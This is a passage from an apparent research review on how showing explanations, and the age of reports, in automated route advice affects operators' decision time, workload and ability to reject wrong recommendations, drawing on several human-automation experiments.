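Together, the two groups that had extra information took significantly longer to decide than the group with none (17.8 seconds against 14.2), a difference of more than three and a half minutes over 60 missions. The abstract links more information to faster decisions and lower workload, but this applies only between those two groups.

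Participants who saw only the final scores took the longest. Everyone given extra information had to judge on each mission whether the program's information was accurate. Those who saw only the scores had to redo the sum to check, while those who saw the calculation could look for a missing or incorrect item. A partial explanation may therefore take an operator more time than a full one. The group with no extra information did not have to judge accuracy, so some of the delay in the other groups probably came from making that judgement and would not occur with a real display.

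The extra time was worthwhile only when participants had a recommendation to check. Those who had extra information then chose the better vehicle significantly more often (p = 0.01). Without a recommendation, they were slower and reported a significantly higher workload, but were no more accurate.

Averaged over all the missions, extra information raised workload by 4.8 points, just short of a significant difference. Workload scores vary so much from person to person that a difference has to reach about five points to be significant, even with 142 participants. With two groups of 20 and equally varied scores, it would have to reach about nine. Wright and colleagues found no significant rise in overall workload in the convoy experiment, but it had 60 participants in three groups, so this is weak evidence that showing the time of report added no workload. A single short item could add two or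 three points without producing a significant difference in any of these experiments.

### Faster decisions, but no better checking

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 193 people received recommendations in the same task. The program was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Everyone saw its final scores, and half also saw how it had calculated them.

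Participants who saw the calculation took an average of 13.5 seconds to make correct decisions, compared with 18.0 seconds for those who did not, and rated their workload lower (53.0 against 57.6). They were also better at accepting right advice while correctly judging whether the information behind it was accurate (94% against 88%), but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

The program's reliability seems to have affected how carefully people used the calculation. Those who saw it rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable program and 65% of those from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people scrutinised the information less when they expected the program to be right. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they couldn't tell whether participants had skipped the information or misunderstood it. The rejection rate for the more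 reliable program is imprecise because each person saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

Participants who saw only the more reliable program's scores rejected 67% of its wrong advice, so the calculation saved time without making people much worse at catching errors. But they didn't use the saved time to catch more errors. This matters for an age cue because its main purpose is to help operators reject outdated advice.

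*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments that compared sparse and fuller displays. On average, people using the fuller displays made correct decisions faster, had a lower workload and accepted correct advice more often. They were not significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the program in general.

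### When time is short

Participants in most of these experiments had more time than they needed. To test the effect of time pressure, Tatasciore and Loft (*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*) gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the program's advice. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A fuller display improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from time pressure.

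Every group in the 2025 experiment took longer than twelve seconds on average, including the one with no extra information. People limited to twelve seconds probably had to skip some of the display or check it less thoroughly. The fuller display still had an overall benefit in Tatasciore and Loft's study, which suggests that removing an explanation is the wrong response to a short deadline, but designers can't expect an explanation to make up for the lack of time.

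A second task may have a similar effect. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency doesn't appear to offset the accuracy people lose when they have other work to do at the same time. The convoy operators also had other tasks, so their situation was closer to this one than to the vehicle task, where people had only the recommendation to deal with.

### How general the pattern is

Bhaskara reviewed five studies of transparency and concluded that it did not appear to affect response time or reported workload. Only three of the five measured response time. Three measured workload, and none of those found that it rose.

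The exception on response time is an experiment Wright and others published in 2015. Participants guided a squad of soldiers and a robot from checkpoint to checkpoint, choosing one of three routes each time instead of accepting or rejecting a single proposal. They spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included an explanation of its route assessment, with or without a forecast of the effect on supplies. They used less fuel with the explanation than with the basic display, but adding the forecast increased fuel use compared with the explanation alone.

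Gegoff and colleagues cite another exception, a study by Guznov and others in which transparency increased workload. Mercado and colleagues also say their result differs from earlier research, which had found that better performance came with more workload and slower responses. The later experiments in the vehicle task mostly agree with Mercado's result, but the 2025 comparison against a condition with no extra information does not.

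The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were more independent. Jessie Chen, who led the work on the SAT model, co-wrote at least four of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, and the six experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all used the same task or a very similar one. The Australian participants were mostly students who had practised for less than an hour. Experienced operators might read the display faster or have learned to ignore most of it.

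### What carries over to the age of a report

With the fuller displays in these experiments, participants could compare the heights of bars that already allowed for traffic and rain instead of adding up numbers. Operators who are given the time of a report have to do that work themselves, so the faster decisions and lower workload probably don't carry over to a display that shows only the time.

The closest parallel in the vehicle task may be the final score without its calculation, which took participants longest because they had to work out the rest themselves. A message such as "six hours old, limit four hours" is more like the complete explanation, since the operator only has to compare two numbers. Reading it should take little time or attention if the operator trusts the limit, but one who stops to question it will take longer.

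The improvement in accepting correct advice might not carry over either. The program in the vehicle task made mistakes by leaving out a factor shown on the map or using the wrong figure for it, so a careful participant could find the error by checking the program against the map. A route planner using an old report may calculate everything correctly and still be wrong, because somebody has since removed the bomb. An operator without newer information has nothing to compare the report with.

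Mercado's experiment is a better match on this point because its program was wrong due to outside information. Participants rejected 14 percentage points more of the wrong advice when the display also named what was uncertain. This supports telling operators why advice may be wrong. However, "it is uncertain how fog will affect speed" names a specific doubt, while an operator who reads "TOR: 6" has to work out what to doubt.

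The effect of time pressure probably carries over to displays of information age. An operator with 12 seconds to decide may read that the information is six hours old but have no time to consider what could have changed since. A short deadline may hinder the use of a bare time more than the use of an explanation, because operators must do most of the interpretation after reading the time.

Gegoff and colleagues attribute the fast decisions in their 2023 experiment partly to icons and graphs, which people may process more easily than the text other researchers used. Replacing text with icons and graphs is less useful for showing the age of information. In the test of formats for radar pictures, students read elapsed minutes faster and more accurately than a clock face, so a short number may already be the best format.

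Reading a single age should take less time than studying a vehicle's scores. Students in that test needed about two seconds to compare two ages. Whether an extra second or two matters depends on what the operator gains. In the earlier example with a half-life of three hours, seeing the age raised the share of good decisions from 52% to 72%. If each mistake loses 30 minutes, the age saves an average of six minutes per recommendation, far more than the time it takes to read. With a half-life of 48 hours, seeing the age changes no decisions, so the time spent reading it is wasted.

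### Always, on request or past a limit

A designer can reduce how much operators have to read by showing the information's age only when they ask for it, or only when it passes a limit. Tatasciore and colleagues tested the on-request option with the program's explanation rather than the information's age, letting participants choose whether to open the explanation on each mission. They expected people to study information more closely if they had chosen to see it.

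The program's advice was wrong on 20% of missions. In the first experiment, 73 participants opened the explanation on 39% of missions, and in the second, 88 participants did so on 43%. The researchers deliberately made the explanation open with no delay and little clutter, because people in a pilot study were already reluctant to ask for it. In both experiments, participants were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they had this choice than when the display was always sparse or always full.

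Choosing may also add to workload. In the first experiment, participants reported a higher workload after the missions on which they could choose, although there were only half as many of these. The second experiment measured workload after every mission and found no significant difference. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people who could ask for information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information, and were about as accurate.

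Asking for a short item can take longer than reading it. Suppose an operator takes one second to decide whether to ask and another to open the item, and asks for it on 40% of recommendations. Suppose also that a quarter of reports are past their limit, and that a warning that isn't normally there takes two extra seconds to take in. These figures are invented, except for the 40%, which is about the proportion in the 2025 experiments.

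| When the item appears | Average cost if it takes 2 s to read | Average cost if it takes 10 s to read |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2.0 s | 10.0 s |
| On request | 2.2 s | 5.4 s |
| Past a limit | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |

Showing information on request nearly halves the attention and time a long explanation takes, but slightly increases what a brief note of the information's age takes. Showing the age on request would save attention and time too if the operator rarely had to think about whether to ask.

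Operators may also ask for the information's age at the wrong times. In the first experiment, participants opened the explanation for missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9), but a larger penalty for mistakes did not significantly affect how often they opened it. A detour based on a six-hour-old report looks no harder to judge than one based on a fresh report, so an operator has no particular reason to check its age. If operators checked 40% of recommendations regardless of age, they would not see the age of 60% of the oldest reports. Some would miss all of them, since 12 of the 73 participants in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never opened the explanation.

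In this example, operators spend the least time reading when the display shows a report's age only after it passes a limit. But the limit has to suit the hazard, and no experiment described here tested showing age this way. This arrangement also hides the ages of newer reports, which the operator needs when comparing those reports with other news, such as a road clearance.

An age that is always visible avoids this problem because operators see it even when they suspect nothing. But it takes attention and time with every recommendation, including those where the age makes no difference, and operators may stop reading it, as many pilots did with the time on their radar pictures. A designer could keep the age in a fixed place and highlight it when it passes the limit. Operators would then need to read it closely only when it is highlighted or when they have news to compare it with, though a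 limit that is too long would leave some stale reports unmarked.
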